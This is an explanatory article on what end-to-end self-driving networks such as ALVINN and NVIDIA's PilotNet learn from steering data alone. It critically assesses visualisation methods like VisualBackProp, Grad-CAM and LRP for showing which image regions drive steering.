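# What end-to-end driving networks learn to attend to, and how visualisation shows it

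## What is an end-to-end driving network, and what can "attending to" something mean?

An end-to-end driving network is a single trained neural network that takes in sensor data, usually camera images, and puts out a steering command or a path for the car to follow. The older way to build a self-driving car divides the work among components. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues, 2019) lists the usual ones: perception and localisation, route-level path planning, a component that decides on immediate behaviour, and a motion controller. Engineers choose what passes between these components, so they can inspect what perception sends to planning and read off the detected cars and lane lines. A plain end-to-end network provides no such list. It may have learned to detect lane lines because doing so reduced its errors in training, but people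 have to examine its internal numbers to find out.

End-to-end driving is older than deep learning. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a very small network that steered a vehicle on public roads. In the early 2000s a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, trained a 50-centimetre model car called DAVE to drive through junk and building debris. In complex surroundings it averaged about 20 metres between crashes. The chip maker NVIDIA returned to the idea in 2015 with far more data and computing power. Its network, first called DAVE-2 and later PilotNet, is the simplest one for seeing how the training works.

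### Behaviour cloning, by way of PilotNet

Behaviour cloning means training a network to reproduce the recorded actions of a human or expert driver. For *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues mounted left, centre and right cameras behind a windshield and recorded video and the human driver's steering. By late March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving, most of it from central New Jersey, by day and by night, in sun, fog, rain and snow. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, sampled those at ten frames a second, and included a larger share of frames from curves to remove a bias towards driving straight.

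Each image needs a label, the answer the network should have given. NVIDIA's label was 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The turning radius describes the path on the road, so it does not depend on the geometry of a particular car. But r is infinite on a straight road, where most driving happens, and a tiny correction from left to right changes it from a huge negative number to a huge positive one. Its inverse, 1/r, passes smoothly through zero. A left-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres has the label −0.02, a straight road has 0, and a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres has +0.002.

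Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to make the mean squared error small over the N training images:

error = (1/N) × Σ (network's 1/r − label's 1/r)²

Nothing in this formula mentions lanes, kerbs or other cars. Whatever the network detects, it detects because doing so brought this one number down.

Recordings of good drivers contain few examples of getting back onto the road, because good drivers are almost never about to leave it. A network trained to copy them makes small errors, which carry the car into positions that are rare in the training data, and there its errors grow. This mismatch between the training data and the situations the car meets is called covariate shift. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as the central weakness of plain behaviour cloning.

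To address this, NVIDIA added training images that showed the road as if the car were off-centre or pointing the wrong way. The left and right cameras supplied two off-centre views. For other shifts, and for all rotations, the team warped the image from the nearest camera, assuming that everything below the horizon lies on flat ground and everything above it is infinitely far away. This distorts cars, poles and trees, but the team judged the distortion harmless at the time. They drew the size of each shift or rotation at random, with twice the spread they had measured in human drivers, and changed the label to a steering command that would bring the car back to the desired position and heading within two seconds. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team's first test robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off it.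 Adding rotated images with corrected steering cured the drift.

### Filters, feature maps and receptive fields

PilotNet has about 250,000 adjustable parameters and nine layers: a fixed image-normalisation layer, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers.

A convolutional layer applies filters, which are small grids of weights, 5 by 5 in PilotNet's first three convolutional layers and 3 by 3 in the last two. The computer lays the grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that turns negative values into zero. It repeats this across the image. The results form a new grid, the feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. For example, a filter with positive weights on its left side and negative ones on its right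 gives high values along vertical edges where a bright area meets a dark one. Training sets the weights, so nobody chooses the patterns. Each filter in the next layer spans all the feature maps of the previous layer, so it can respond to combinations of their patterns.

Each layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps. *Autonomous Driving with a Deep Dual-Model Solution for Steering and Braking Control* (2024) lists 24, 36 and 48 for the first three layers of PilotNet. Each filter applies the same few weights across the whole image, so the network has far more connections than parameters. Bojarski and colleagues count about 27 million connections and 250,000 parameters, or roughly a hundred connections per parameter on average.

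Stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. The first three layers of PilotNet use a stride of two, which roughly halves the width and height of the map each time. The receptive field of a unit is the part of the camera image that can affect its value. Calculated from PilotNet's filter sizes and strides, it is 5 pixels across after the first layer, then 13, 29, 45 and finally 61. Each value in the last feature map therefore summarises a patch of up to 61 by 61 pixels, so enlarging that map to cover the camera image shows only approximately which part of the image produced a value.

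The fully connected layers reduce all the values in the last feature maps to one number, 1/r. The designers meant the convolutional layers to extract features and the fully connected layers to act as the controller, but they noted that these roles can't be cleanly separated in a network trained end to end. So a lane edge that appears clearly in a feature map shows that the information is available at that layer, but its effect on the steering depends on all the later layers.

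The 2016 network controlled only the steering, while the car's adaptive cruise control handled the speed. Once trained, the network used only the centre camera. A reply under NVIDIA's blog post on the project, *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, confirms that each steering decision was based on the current frame alone.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Before road trials NVIDIA tested its networks in a simulator made from recorded video. The simulator showed the network a frame, applied its steering command to a model of the car, and warped the next frame to fit the car's new position. When the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted one human intervention and put the car back. The team assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds and defined

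autonomy = (1 − (number of interventions × 6 seconds) / elapsed time in seconds) × 100

Ten interventions in 600 seconds give (1 − 60/600) × 100 = 90%, so a score of 90% means an average of one intervention a minute. On the road, the team measured the fraction of time that the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It reported about 98% for a typical trip from its office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands. The car also drove ten miles of the Garden State Parkway without an intervention. These results are of historical interest and come from a car that followed lanes under supervision.

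The simulator was a closed-loop test: the network's actions changed what it received next. An open-loop test compares the network's predictions with what the driver did on a recorded drive, so a bad prediction doesn't affect the next frame. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) showed in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that they can reveal little about how well a network drives. They trained a varied set of networks in the urban driving simulator CARLA, measured their prediction errors on recorded drives, and then let them drive. The correlation between prediction error and driving performance was surprisingly weak, and two networks with the same error could drive dramatically differently. One reason is that errors alternating between left and right make the car wobble around the correct path, while errors of the same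 average size that always point left take it off the road.

Open-loop scores can also penalise a safe path just because the recorded driver chose another. In the closed-loop tests of *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, two planners got driving scores only 0.02 apart, one by driving more aggressively and the other by committing proportionally fewer infractions. Replaying logged drives could not have revealed this trade-off, because a replay fixes in advance how far the car gets. *DriveE2E* (2025) argues that open-loop tests still have some value when the scenarios are complex and varied enough, but it also considers closed-loop tests essential. Closed-loop tests have their own problems, mainly that a simulator differs from a real road.

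### From a steering angle to scored paths

By 2020 PilotNet predicted a trajectory instead of a steering angle. The same steering angle leads to different paths depending on the car and the surface and slope of the road, and it does not show where the car will be a few seconds later. Each trajectory consisted of 100 points in three dimensions, one metre apart, which a separate controller followed. The network predicted a trajectory for each of seven manoeuvres, including keeping the lane, the two halves of a lane change and taking an exit, and an external navigation system chose which to use. ResNet-type convolutional layers, which add a layer's input back to its output, replaced the plain ones. On highways the system averaged about 500 km between human takeovers, compared with about 10 km for early versions.

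The training signal also changed, and this matters more than the distance for the question of what a network learns by itself. NVIDIA's labellers marked the edges of the lane, the centre line between them became the target path, and the network also learned to predict the lane boundaries. This PilotNet was therefore trained with labels showing where the lane was, unlike the 2016 version.

Guan and colleagues call the term "end-to-end" overloaded. Many current systems still produce recognisable intermediate outputs, such as maps of the scene from above or lists of objects. They count as end-to-end because their designers train the parts that produce these outputs towards the final plan. Most systems now predict trajectories, and many use transformers, which are networks built around attention layers. For each query, which may represent a candidate path, an attention layer assigns a weight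 to every region of the image. The weights sum to one, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the regions' features.

A recent example is the planner in *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which scores a fixed set of candidate trajectories and drives the best one. The set combines 1,024 path shapes with 256 speed profiles, making 262,144 trajectories. Scoring each of them in detail would take too much computation, so the network first scores shapes and speeds separately, narrows them in two rounds to 20 of each, and scores only the remaining 400 combinations in detail. Its training targets include the human driver's trajectory and a rule-based program's assessments of safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. In closed-loop tests on the Bench2Drive benchmark, it completed 70% of the routes successfully.

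Two details of SparseDriveV2's design make it harder to find out what the planner relies on. First, candidate paths can draw on the camera features through ordinary attention or through a method that samples the features along the path. The second method scored better, and with it, where the planner gets its information depends partly on where the candidate path runs. Second, SparseDriveV2 encodes ego status (the car's own speed, acceleration and route command) and adds it to every candidate before the camera features, and the final score does not show how much each source contributed.

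### Four meanings of "attends to"

Suppose a car approaches a van parked at the right edge of an unmarked road, and someone reports that the driving network "attends to" the van. This could mean four things.

"Attending to" a van could refer to activation, meaning that some unit or feature map inside the network has high values over the van. In that case, the network's layers distinguish the van from the road around it, but later layers may still give those values no weight.

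Attending to the van could mean that the steering output is sensitive to the van's pixels. This can be measured by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. But the calculation only describes tiny changes around one particular image, and a network that barely responds when the van is slightly darkened can still respond strongly when the van is absent.

In a transformer, "attending to" a van could mean that an attention layer gives the van's region some of the attention weight, say 0.3 of the total for some query. The weight sets the region's share in the mixture at that layer. How much that share affects the network's output depends on the features the weight multiplies and on what later layers do with the result.

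It could also mean that the driving changes when somebody paints the van out of the image, or moves it half a metre, and runs the network again. Only this last statement is a causal claim about the van and the driving. The other three can suggest where to intervene, and Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) used one of them that way in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*. They computed from PilotNet's activations which regions ought to matter, then shifted the pixels in those regions and measured the change in steering.

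Interventions can also mislead. When a van is painted out of an image, the network may be reacting to the patch left behind, which may look unlike anything in the training data. A change in the output for one recorded frame is also an open-loop result, so it does not show what would happen in a moving car. The network may correct the change at the next frame, or the same small change may recur in every frame until the car leaves its lane. The following sections state which of the four each method measures.

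## What features does a network learn when steering is its only training signal?

Networks trained only to steer have developed detectors for road edges, painted lines and whole road shapes, although nobody labelled these features. The clearest evidence comes from ALVINN, which was so small that Dean Pomerleau could draw its hidden units' weights as pictures. The better-known pictures of PilotNet from 2016 are weaker evidence than NVIDIA claimed in the captions. Both kinds of picture concern only activation and don't show how much it affects the steering.

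### ALVINN's hidden units, drawn as pictures

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) describes a network with 1,217 inputs: 960 from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, 256 from a laser range finder, and one indicating whether the road in the previous frame was lighter or darker than its surroundings. Every input fed all 29 units of a single hidden layer, and each hidden unit fed all 46 outputs. Forty-five outputs represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the vehicle steered in the direction of the most active one. Pomerleau trained this version on 1,200 computer-generated road images because collecting enough varied real ones would have been difficult.

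Each hidden unit has one weight for every camera pixel. Pomerleau displayed these weights in the same 30 by 32 grid as the image, with white squares for positive weights and black squares for negative ones. The unit responds most to an image that is bright where the squares are white and dark where they are black. A separate strip shows the unit's weights to the steering outputs, and so which way the unit pushes the steering when it is active. Unlike a weight in one of PilotNet's filters, each pixel weight belongs to one fixed position in the image, so a single hidden unit can represent "road on the left".

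The detectors the network learned depended on how much the training roads varied in width. When all the roads had the same width, the typical hidden unit was a template for a whole road, or for two or three roads in different positions. For example, one unit responded to a light-coloured road slightly left of centre and also to one slightly right of centre, and had positive weights to both slight left and slight right turns. When the widths varied a lot, Pomerleau found units that detected a single edge. A template for the whole road also gives its centre if every road is equally wide, but when widths vary, a left edge in a given place could belong to a narrow road or a wide one. The left-edge unit therefore supported a broad range of directions and had to be combined with right-edge units to narrow that range.

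Pomerleau's 1989 network had a second training signal besides steering. Its 46th output had to indicate whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, which requires some way of telling the two apart. The network in his later paper *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* had no such output. It had 960 camera inputs, five hidden units and 30 steering outputs, and it learned from real images in about five minutes while a person drove. On single-lane roads it developed detectors for road edges and for road-shaped regions of similar brightness, and on a lined two-lane highway it developed detectors for the painted lines.

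Pomerleau printed the highway network's weights before training and after 10, 20 and 50 rounds. By the end, diagonal black and white bands had formed that matched the yellow line down the centre and the white line down the right edge. The untrained weights serve as a control. They came from the same architecture, so the bands must have come from training. The same kind of network also formed different detectors when trained on different roads, so the architecture alone can't explain which ones appear.

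### Where the weight pictures fall short

In his thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), Pomerleau acknowledged the limits of interpreting pictures of a unit's weights by eye. One unit that looked like a detector for a road on the left also had negative weights in the middle of that road. He concluded that the shape's border affected the unit more than its interior did. He also found it puzzling that a left-edge detector had large weights along the far right of the image.

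He therefore added a measurement he called sensitivity analysis. He presented roads at systematically varied positions and angles, recorded each hidden unit's activation, and multiplied it by the unit's weight to the correct steering output to get the unit's contribution to that output. In one network with four hidden units, two worked against the correct output on almost every road. Further measurement showed that they were suppressing wrong outputs, which the pictures had not revealed. Another network had trained on a road without left turns. Its weight pictures showed no obvious fault, but the measurement showed that the network strongly suppressed the correct output whenever the road required a left turn.

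In the 1989 network, the hidden units' weights from the range finder looked sensible. Obstacles beside the expected road raised a unit's activation, and obstacles on the road lowered it. But when Pomerleau replaced the range finder's input with a constant, obstacle-free image, the network did not drive noticeably worse. A feature that is easy to recognise in the weights can therefore matter very little to the steering on the roads tested.

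### Why steering errors can train a road detector

Suppose the last step of a network is a weighted sum, prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is the activation of some feature detector. The squared error on one image is (prediction − target)², and its slope with respect to one weight w is 2 × (prediction − target) × x. Averaging over the training images, written E[…], and dropping the 2, which only rescales the training steps, gives

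gradient for w = E[(prediction − target) · x]

Each training step moves w a little in the direction opposite to this gradient.

Suppose a detector responds to a road edge leaning left, with x = 1 on left-hand bends and x = 0 elsewhere. All weights start at zero, so every prediction is 0, and the steering label on these bends is −0.02. The product of the error and x is (0 − (−0.02)) × 1 = +0.02 on a bend and 0 elsewhere. The average is positive, so training lowers the detector's weight w, and the prediction on bends moves towards −0.02. The network thus learns to use the road edge from the driver's steering, without anyone labelling the edge.

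If a feature x, such as cloud brightness, has an average of zero and is unrelated to steering and independent of the other features, the gradient for its weight w reduces to w · E[x²]. This has the same sign as w, so each sufficiently small step shrinks the weight towards zero, whatever its starting value.

Real features overlap, since the left and right edges of a road usually bend together. Let r be what remains of x after subtracting the weighted sum of the other features that comes closest to it. At the minimum of the error, the gradient is zero for every weight. Because r is itself a weighted sum of features, E[(prediction − target) · r] is zero as well. The other features have no correlation left with r, so E[prediction · r] is just w · E[r²], and therefore

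w = E[r · target] / E[r²]

So a feature keeps a weight only if it helps predict the steering beyond what the other features provide. If two detectors are exact duplicates, r is zero and the formula doesn't apply, because the data determine only their combined effect.

This result is exact for a final weighted sum with fixed features. In earlier layers, the gradient multiplies the same steering error by the weights that lead from a detector to the output, so detectors that contribute to the steering receive corrections. A detector whose outgoing weights are all zero receives none and may keep its random initial filter, but it will still show activity in an activation map. Pomerleau argued similarly that his two apparently harmful units had to be useful somewhere, because gradient descent and weight decay (which continually shrinks all weights towards zero) would otherwise have removed their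 influence.

The argument explains how road detectors can arise without labels, but it also applies to any other feature that correlates with steering in the training data. On one short stretch of highway, the size of a patch of grass in the corner of the image indicated how far left the vehicle was, and Pomerleau found large weights on those pixels.

### PilotNet on a dirt road and in a forest

For PilotNet, Bojarski and colleagues could not draw the weights in the same way, because a 5 by 5 filter is too small to contain a picture of a road. They instead showed feature maps from the first two convolutional layers for two camera images. The maps clearly trace the outline of the unpaved road in one image and contain mostly noise for the other, which shows a forest with no road. The team concluded that the network had learned to detect useful road features with only the human steering angle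 as its training signal.

That conclusion may well be right, given the gradient argument and ALVINN's weights, but the two images do little to establish it. They are two examples judged by eye, and Bojarski and colleagues showed no maps from an untrained network or from one trained on another task. The maps also come from the first two layers, where receptive fields are at most 13 pixels wide. Units there can respond to a short piece of edge, but they can't distinguish the edge of a road from the edge of a shed. A person sees the long outline by viewing many of these responses side by side.

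First-layer filters also often become edge and blob detectors whatever the network is trained to do, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found units resembling edge, ridge, corner and blob detectors in a network that classifies small photographs of objects. The network in *Rotation-invariant convolutional neural networks for galaxy morphology prediction* (2015), which was trained on pictures of galaxies, learned edge filters too. Many of them seemed to detect curved edges, which fits the round shapes in its images, so the training data can affect even the first layer. PilotNet's first layer may be similarly biased towards the edges of roads, but two feature-map pictures aren't enough to show this.

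The most useful control comes from *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022), which measured how strongly a network's first-layer filters, taken together, respond to coarse, medium and fine patterns. Networks that started from different random weights ended with nearly identical response profiles, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, and these profiles were almost unrelated to those of the untrained filters. Even networks trained on random labels, which carry no information about the images' content, had profiles that correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those of normally trained networks. In another test, deep networks with the first layer frozen at its random initial weights performed almost as well as those with a trained first layer, because later layers compensated.

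Chowers and Weiss trace the common profile mainly to the statistics of small image patches and to the way gradient descent works. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, and training makes the first layer remove much of this redundancy. Values ten pixels apart had a correlation above 0.5 in the raw images and in the output of untrained filters, but only about 0.2 in the output of trained filters. This filtering damps evenly coloured areas and leaves the borders between them, which would include the outline of a dirt road. Outlines like those in the NVIDIA maps could therefore appear without any learning about steering. PilotNet's first layer may still have learned something specific to roads, because Chowers and Weiss studied networks that classified objects and faces, and their measure ignores the direction in which an edge runs.

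*A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) applied visualisation methods to untrained networks with random weights and still produced convincing pictures. It points out that if an untrained network can produce the same picture as a trained one, the picture is evidence about the architecture and not about the training. To test this for PilotNet, one could run the same two images through the network before training, and through a copy trained with the steering labels shuffled among the images. If the road stood out as clearly in those maps as in the published ones, the published maps would be no evidence of learning to steer.

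Bojarski and colleagues took the noise in the forest maps to mean that the network finds no useful information in the image, but an ordinary edge detector would also give scattered responses, because foliage has short edges everywhere. The network also still produces a steering command when its maps are noisy. Its later layers turn any activations into a value of 1/r, and PilotNet has no output that means "no road here". All its training frames came from drivers keeping to a lane, so the training error did not directly constrain its output in a forest.

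In *From Pixels to Actions*, Heylen, Iven and colleagues (2018) trained NVIDIA's architecture on data from the video game GTA V. At a three-way crossing, the car drove straight ahead and off the road. They attributed this to equal training on left and right turns. When two opposite turns are equally common, a network with one output minimises squared error by predicting their average, which is straight ahead. A single number can't represent both turns, whereas ALVINN's row of outputs could show a separate peak for each branch of a fork.

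### Pictures from later steering networks

Later studies report similar features and mostly share the weakness of the 2016 pictures. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) shows maps from the first three layers of networks trained on different styles of driving. The maps for simple driving respond mainly to the road boundaries and moderately to lane markings, while those for more rigorous driving respond clearly to solid lane markings and only slightly to dashed ones. This looks like the dependence on training that Pomerleau found. However, each network received an image from its own driving scenario, so the differences may come from the scenes rather than the training. Showing every network the same images would have separated the two explanations.

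The network in *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) was trained with steering angles as its only signal, and its visualisations highlight road markings and road borders. After further training, they also highlight traffic cones. Cones are more specific than edges, but they are also brightly coloured and sharply outlined, so here too a comparison with an untrained network would have helped.

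Heylen and colleagues published no pictures of filters or activations, but they did compare networks trained on colour and greyscale images of highway driving. With NVIDIA's architecture, the mean squared error was 809 in colour and 849 in greyscale in one configuration. With the AlexNet architecture, it was 737 in colour and 717 in greyscale. They judged the difference insignificant. The networks therefore gained little from colour on these roads, which fits a reliance on lines and edges that stand out by brightness alone. Heylen and colleagues later froze the convolutional layers because these had "already been trained to detect the important features", but this was an assumption, as they had not examined the layers.

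*Driving Experience Transfer Method for End-to-End Control of Self-Driving Cars* (2018) extended plain activation maps by averaging the feature maps with weights from the last layer of the steering network. A feature map that contributes little to the steering command therefore adds little to the picture.

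## How do saliency maps find the parts of the scene that set the steering?

A saliency map is an overlay that scores each region of an image by its estimated influence on a network's output. PilotNet has dozens of feature maps in each convolutional layer, and NVIDIA wanted one picture that people could read while the car was driving. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) describes the method developed for this, which takes less computation than running the steering network. Its saliency maps mostly highlight things a human driver would also use, and moving the highlighted regions changes the steering. But the method never uses the layers that turn features into a steering command, so a saliency map alone can't show that a highlighted object affects the steering.

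### VisualBackProp, step by step

The last convolutional layer should hold the information most relevant to steering, but its feature maps are coarse. The early layers have sharp maps with a lot of irrelevant detail. VisualBackProp uses the coarse maps to filter the sharp ones:

1. Average all the feature maps of each convolutional layer into one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the last layer's averaged map to the size of the map below it, using a deconvolution. This copies each value to all the positions that the filter covered and adds the copies where they overlap. All its weights are 1 and its added constants are 0.
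3. Multiply the enlarged map, position by position, by the averaged map of the layer below.
4. Enlarge the product and multiply again, layer by layer, until the mask has the size of the camera image.
5. Rescale the mask so that its values lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the image is a single row, the lower layer's averaged map is (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.8) and the upper layer's is (1.0, 0.1). With a filter two positions wide and a stride of two, enlarging the upper map gives (1.0, 1.0, 0.1, 0.1). Multiplying the two maps position by position gives (0.2, 0.9, 0.01, 0.08). The strong edge at 0.9 keeps its value, but the one at 0.8 drops to 0.08 because the upper layer responded weakly there.

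Averaging can hide a feature that only one filter detects. NetSVF, one of the steering networks in the VisualBackProp paper, has 128 feature maps in its last convolutional layer. If one map has the value 1 at some position and the rest have 0, the average there is about 0.008. A position where all 128 maps have the value 0.1 is about 13 times as bright, even if the later layers use only the single strong map. After rescaling, any mask that isn't completely uniform has a bright region, so the brightness doesn't show whether anything in the image mattered much.

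Bojarski and colleagues also gave a mathematical justification. They considered every path from a pixel, through one active unit in each layer, to the last convolutional layer. Leaving aside the constants that units add, they defined

contribution of a pixel = pixel value × Σ over paths (product of the weights along the path)

and proved that VisualBackProp computes, up to a constant factor,

score of a pixel = pixel value × Σ over paths (product of the activations along the path)

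Bojarski and colleagues argued that the difference between the two formulas is small when the filters are small, because there are then few paths. This argument is weak because weights can be negative, while these activations can't. If a pixel has two paths with equal activations and weights of +0.5 and −0.5, its contributions cancel, but VisualBackProp adds two positive numbers. They left open whether the two formulas rank pixels in nearly the same order. Both formulas stop at the last convolutional layer, so *Multimodal End-to-End Learning for Autonomous Steering in Adverse Road and Weather Conditions* (2020) describes the mask as showing the areas that cause activation in that layer. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) calls the method a heuristic.

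### What the masks highlighted

The PilotNet masks that Bojarski and colleagues published in 2017 highlight dashed and solid lane lines and the bases of cars, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line in the same image. On a street without painted lanes, the mask highlights the parked cars along the edge of the road, and in another image it highlights the grass beside the road.

The monitor in the test car also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle. As far as the team knew, the training data contained no such vehicle, particularly not in that pose. If so, PilotNet must have responded to something this vehicle shares with more familiar objects, perhaps the outline where it meets the road, rather than having learned to detect construction vehicles specifically.

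The VisualBackProp paper trained NetSVF and a second network on 190,000 greyscale road images from a public data set by the online school Udacity, labelled only with the steering-wheel angle. It shows masks for an example image at six points in training, from a tenth of a pass through the training data to 32 passes. The lane markings emerged gradually in the masks. This comparison is limited to isolated examples, and the network had already trained on about 19,000 images by the first mask.

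Other masks show how the highlighted cue changes with the scene. When the left lane marking disappears between two consecutive frames, the highlight moves to the right one. On a shaded road, the mask highlights only the stretches of marking between the shadows. Some masks highlight other cars but not the lane markings. For one sharp turn, the mask highlights a poor cue and the predicted steering-wheel angle is wrong by about 21 degrees. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) built on this link by training a second model to predict PilotNet's steering error from its masks. Such a predictor can be useful even if the masks don't explain the steering, since it needs only a correlation between masks and errors.

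### Moving the highlighted regions

To test whether the highlighted objects control the steering, Bojarski and colleagues selected all pixels where PilotNet's mask exceeded a threshold, then dilated the selected regions by 30 pixels. They found this amount by trial, but it widens a single pixel to 61 pixels, which is the width of the receptive field of a unit in PilotNet's last convolutional layer.

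They then shifted only the dilated salient regions, only the background, or the whole image sideways. For each size of shift, they recorded the change in PilotNet's predicted 1/r and took the median over 200 images. Moving the salient regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as moving the whole image. Moving only the background had a much smaller effect.

This is much better evidence than the masks alone, because the team changed the image and measured the final steering command, so the result includes the effect of the fully connected layers. It shows that, on a typical image, the selected regions together carry most of the information about where the road is. The proportional response also fits the training data, which included artificially shifted views labelled with the steering needed to bring the car back.

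However, Bojarski and colleagues moved all the salient regions of an image at once. If an image contains two lane lines and a construction vehicle, the lane lines could account for the whole effect. To test whether the vehicle affected the steering, they would have had to move it alone. A median over 200 images can also look good when the method fails on a sizeable minority of them.

The paper doesn't compare the dilated regions with regions chosen another way, either. The dilated regions contain lane lines, cars and road borders, and so probably most of the strong edges in the lower part of the image. Much of the rest is sky and asphalt, and sliding a patch of plain asphalt sideways hardly changes the image. A simple edge detector might have selected regions that did equally well in the test. The paper also doesn't report how much of the image the dilated regions covered, and larger regions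 would have more effect. Moving randomly placed regions of the same total size would have controlled for size.

The network may also react to traces of the edit, here the seams and gaps around the moved regions, as it may when a van is painted out of an image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that the results of such tests depend on the size of the altered pieces and on what replaces them. Moving the background also creates seams around the same regions but has only a small effect, which is evidence against a large artefact.

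### The missing fully connected layers

VisualBackProp's recipe uses the activations of the convolutional layers and nothing after them. Take a simplified steering network in which the last convolutional layer has a single feature map with two values, L for the left lane line and R for the right one. The steering command is

1/r = 0.02 × L − 0.02 × R

Positive values mean a right turn, so the left line pushes the car to the right and the right line pushes it to the left. If L and R are both 1, the pushes cancel and the car drives straight. Swapping the two weights makes the car respond to each line in the wrong direction, and setting both to zero makes it stop responding to the lines. VisualBackProp produces the same mask for the original, swapped and zero weights, with both lines highlighted equally.

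So the mask can't show whether a region makes the network steer left or right, or whether the later layers use the region at all. The shift test measures the steering output, so it shows whether the later layers use the salient regions as a group. It also shows how the steering changes when these regions move left or right, but not which way each object makes the network steer when it stays in place.

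Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021), in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*, raised the same objection and tried to fix the problem. They trained a network to drive an electric wheelchair around a rectangular course and to stop at a stop sign. Five convolutional layers reduce each camera image to 128 feature maps, each containing a single value. The original method averages these 128 values and enlarges the result into a uniform patch, so the deepest layer gives no information about where in the image the important region lies.

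Kobayashi and Enomoto's version extends the backward pass through the fully connected layers. In each of these layers, it sets the top 10% of the weights to 1 and the rest to 0. It also rescales the features of every layer to between 0 and 1, because a few extreme values could otherwise blur the highlight over the whole image. The modified masks highlighted the stop sign and objects on a shelf at a corner, which they considered similar to what the driver looked at. The method still replaces the actual weights with ones and zeros, and its mask has no sign to show whether a highlighted area pushes the steering left or right.

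### Gradients, Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Three other common methods do start from the output. Researchers developed them mainly to explain an image classifier's score for one class, such as "cat", so several details change when the output is a steering command.

Gradient saliency measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. For a classifier, this is the slope of a class score. For PilotNet, it would be the slope of 1/r, and a positive value would mean that brightening the pixel turns the car further right. In the two-line example, the gradient is +0.02 for the left line and −0.02 for the right line, so it shows both lines and which way brightening each one turns the car. People often display only the absolute values, which discards the direction.

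*Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) computed gradient maps for copies of NVIDIA's network trained with different amounts of artificially altered data. The maps highlighted lane markers for the copies trained with little or moderate alteration, but almost nothing for the copy trained with heavy alteration, which steered poorly. A network that predicts nearly the same steering angle for every image has gradients close to zero, so an almost empty map can correctly describe a bad network. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* nevertheless found no notable use of gradient methods in end-to-end driving as of 2020.

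Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value gives a related map, gradient × input, which estimates how much the pixel's current value contributes to the output. In a linear network without added constants, these contributions sum to the output. But if black has the value 0, a black tyre scores zero however strongly the steering depends on it.

Grad-CAM works with the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of pixels. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the definition:

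weight of a feature map = average, over all its positions, of the output's gradient

mask = ReLU(Σ over feature maps (weight × feature map))

ReLU turns negative values into zero. In a classifier, this removes the regions that count against the class. With 1/r as the output, it removes the regions that push the car to the left, so a user has to leave out the ReLU or make a second mask for −1/r.

Grad-CAM averages each feature map's gradients over all positions, which can hide parts of the scene that affect the steering. Suppose a feature map responds to two painted lines, with a gradient of +0.02 at the left line and −0.02 at the right. The average is zero, so the map adds nothing to the mask, although both lines affect the steering. Whether a line calls for a left or a right correction depends mostly on where it is, and averaging removes that information. This matters less for a classifier,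 because a cat gets the same label on either side of the picture.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output value and distributes it backwards. Each unit passes its amount to the units below in proportion to what they contributed:

share of a lower unit = (its activation × its weight) / (sum of activation × weight over all lower units)

A classifier usually has a high score for LRP to distribute, but a steering network's output is near zero on a straight road because the pushes to the left and right cancel. In the two-line example, the sum in the denominator is exactly zero. Some versions of LRP add a constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but the map is then blank because there is no output to distribute. LRP is therefore least informative on straight roads, which make up most driving.

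Bojarski and colleagues ran LRP on the two Udacity networks and got pictures very similar to VisualBackProp's. LRP took 24.6 milliseconds per image, while VisualBackProp took 2.0 milliseconds. The similarity is weak support for VisualBackProp. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, show that the basic LRP rule is equivalent to gradient × input in networks made of linear layers, max-pooling and ReLU. Adebayo and colleagues found that gradient × input often looks like the input image whatever the network has learned. However, NVIDIA used a large constant of 100 in its version of LRP, so the equivalence may not hold there.

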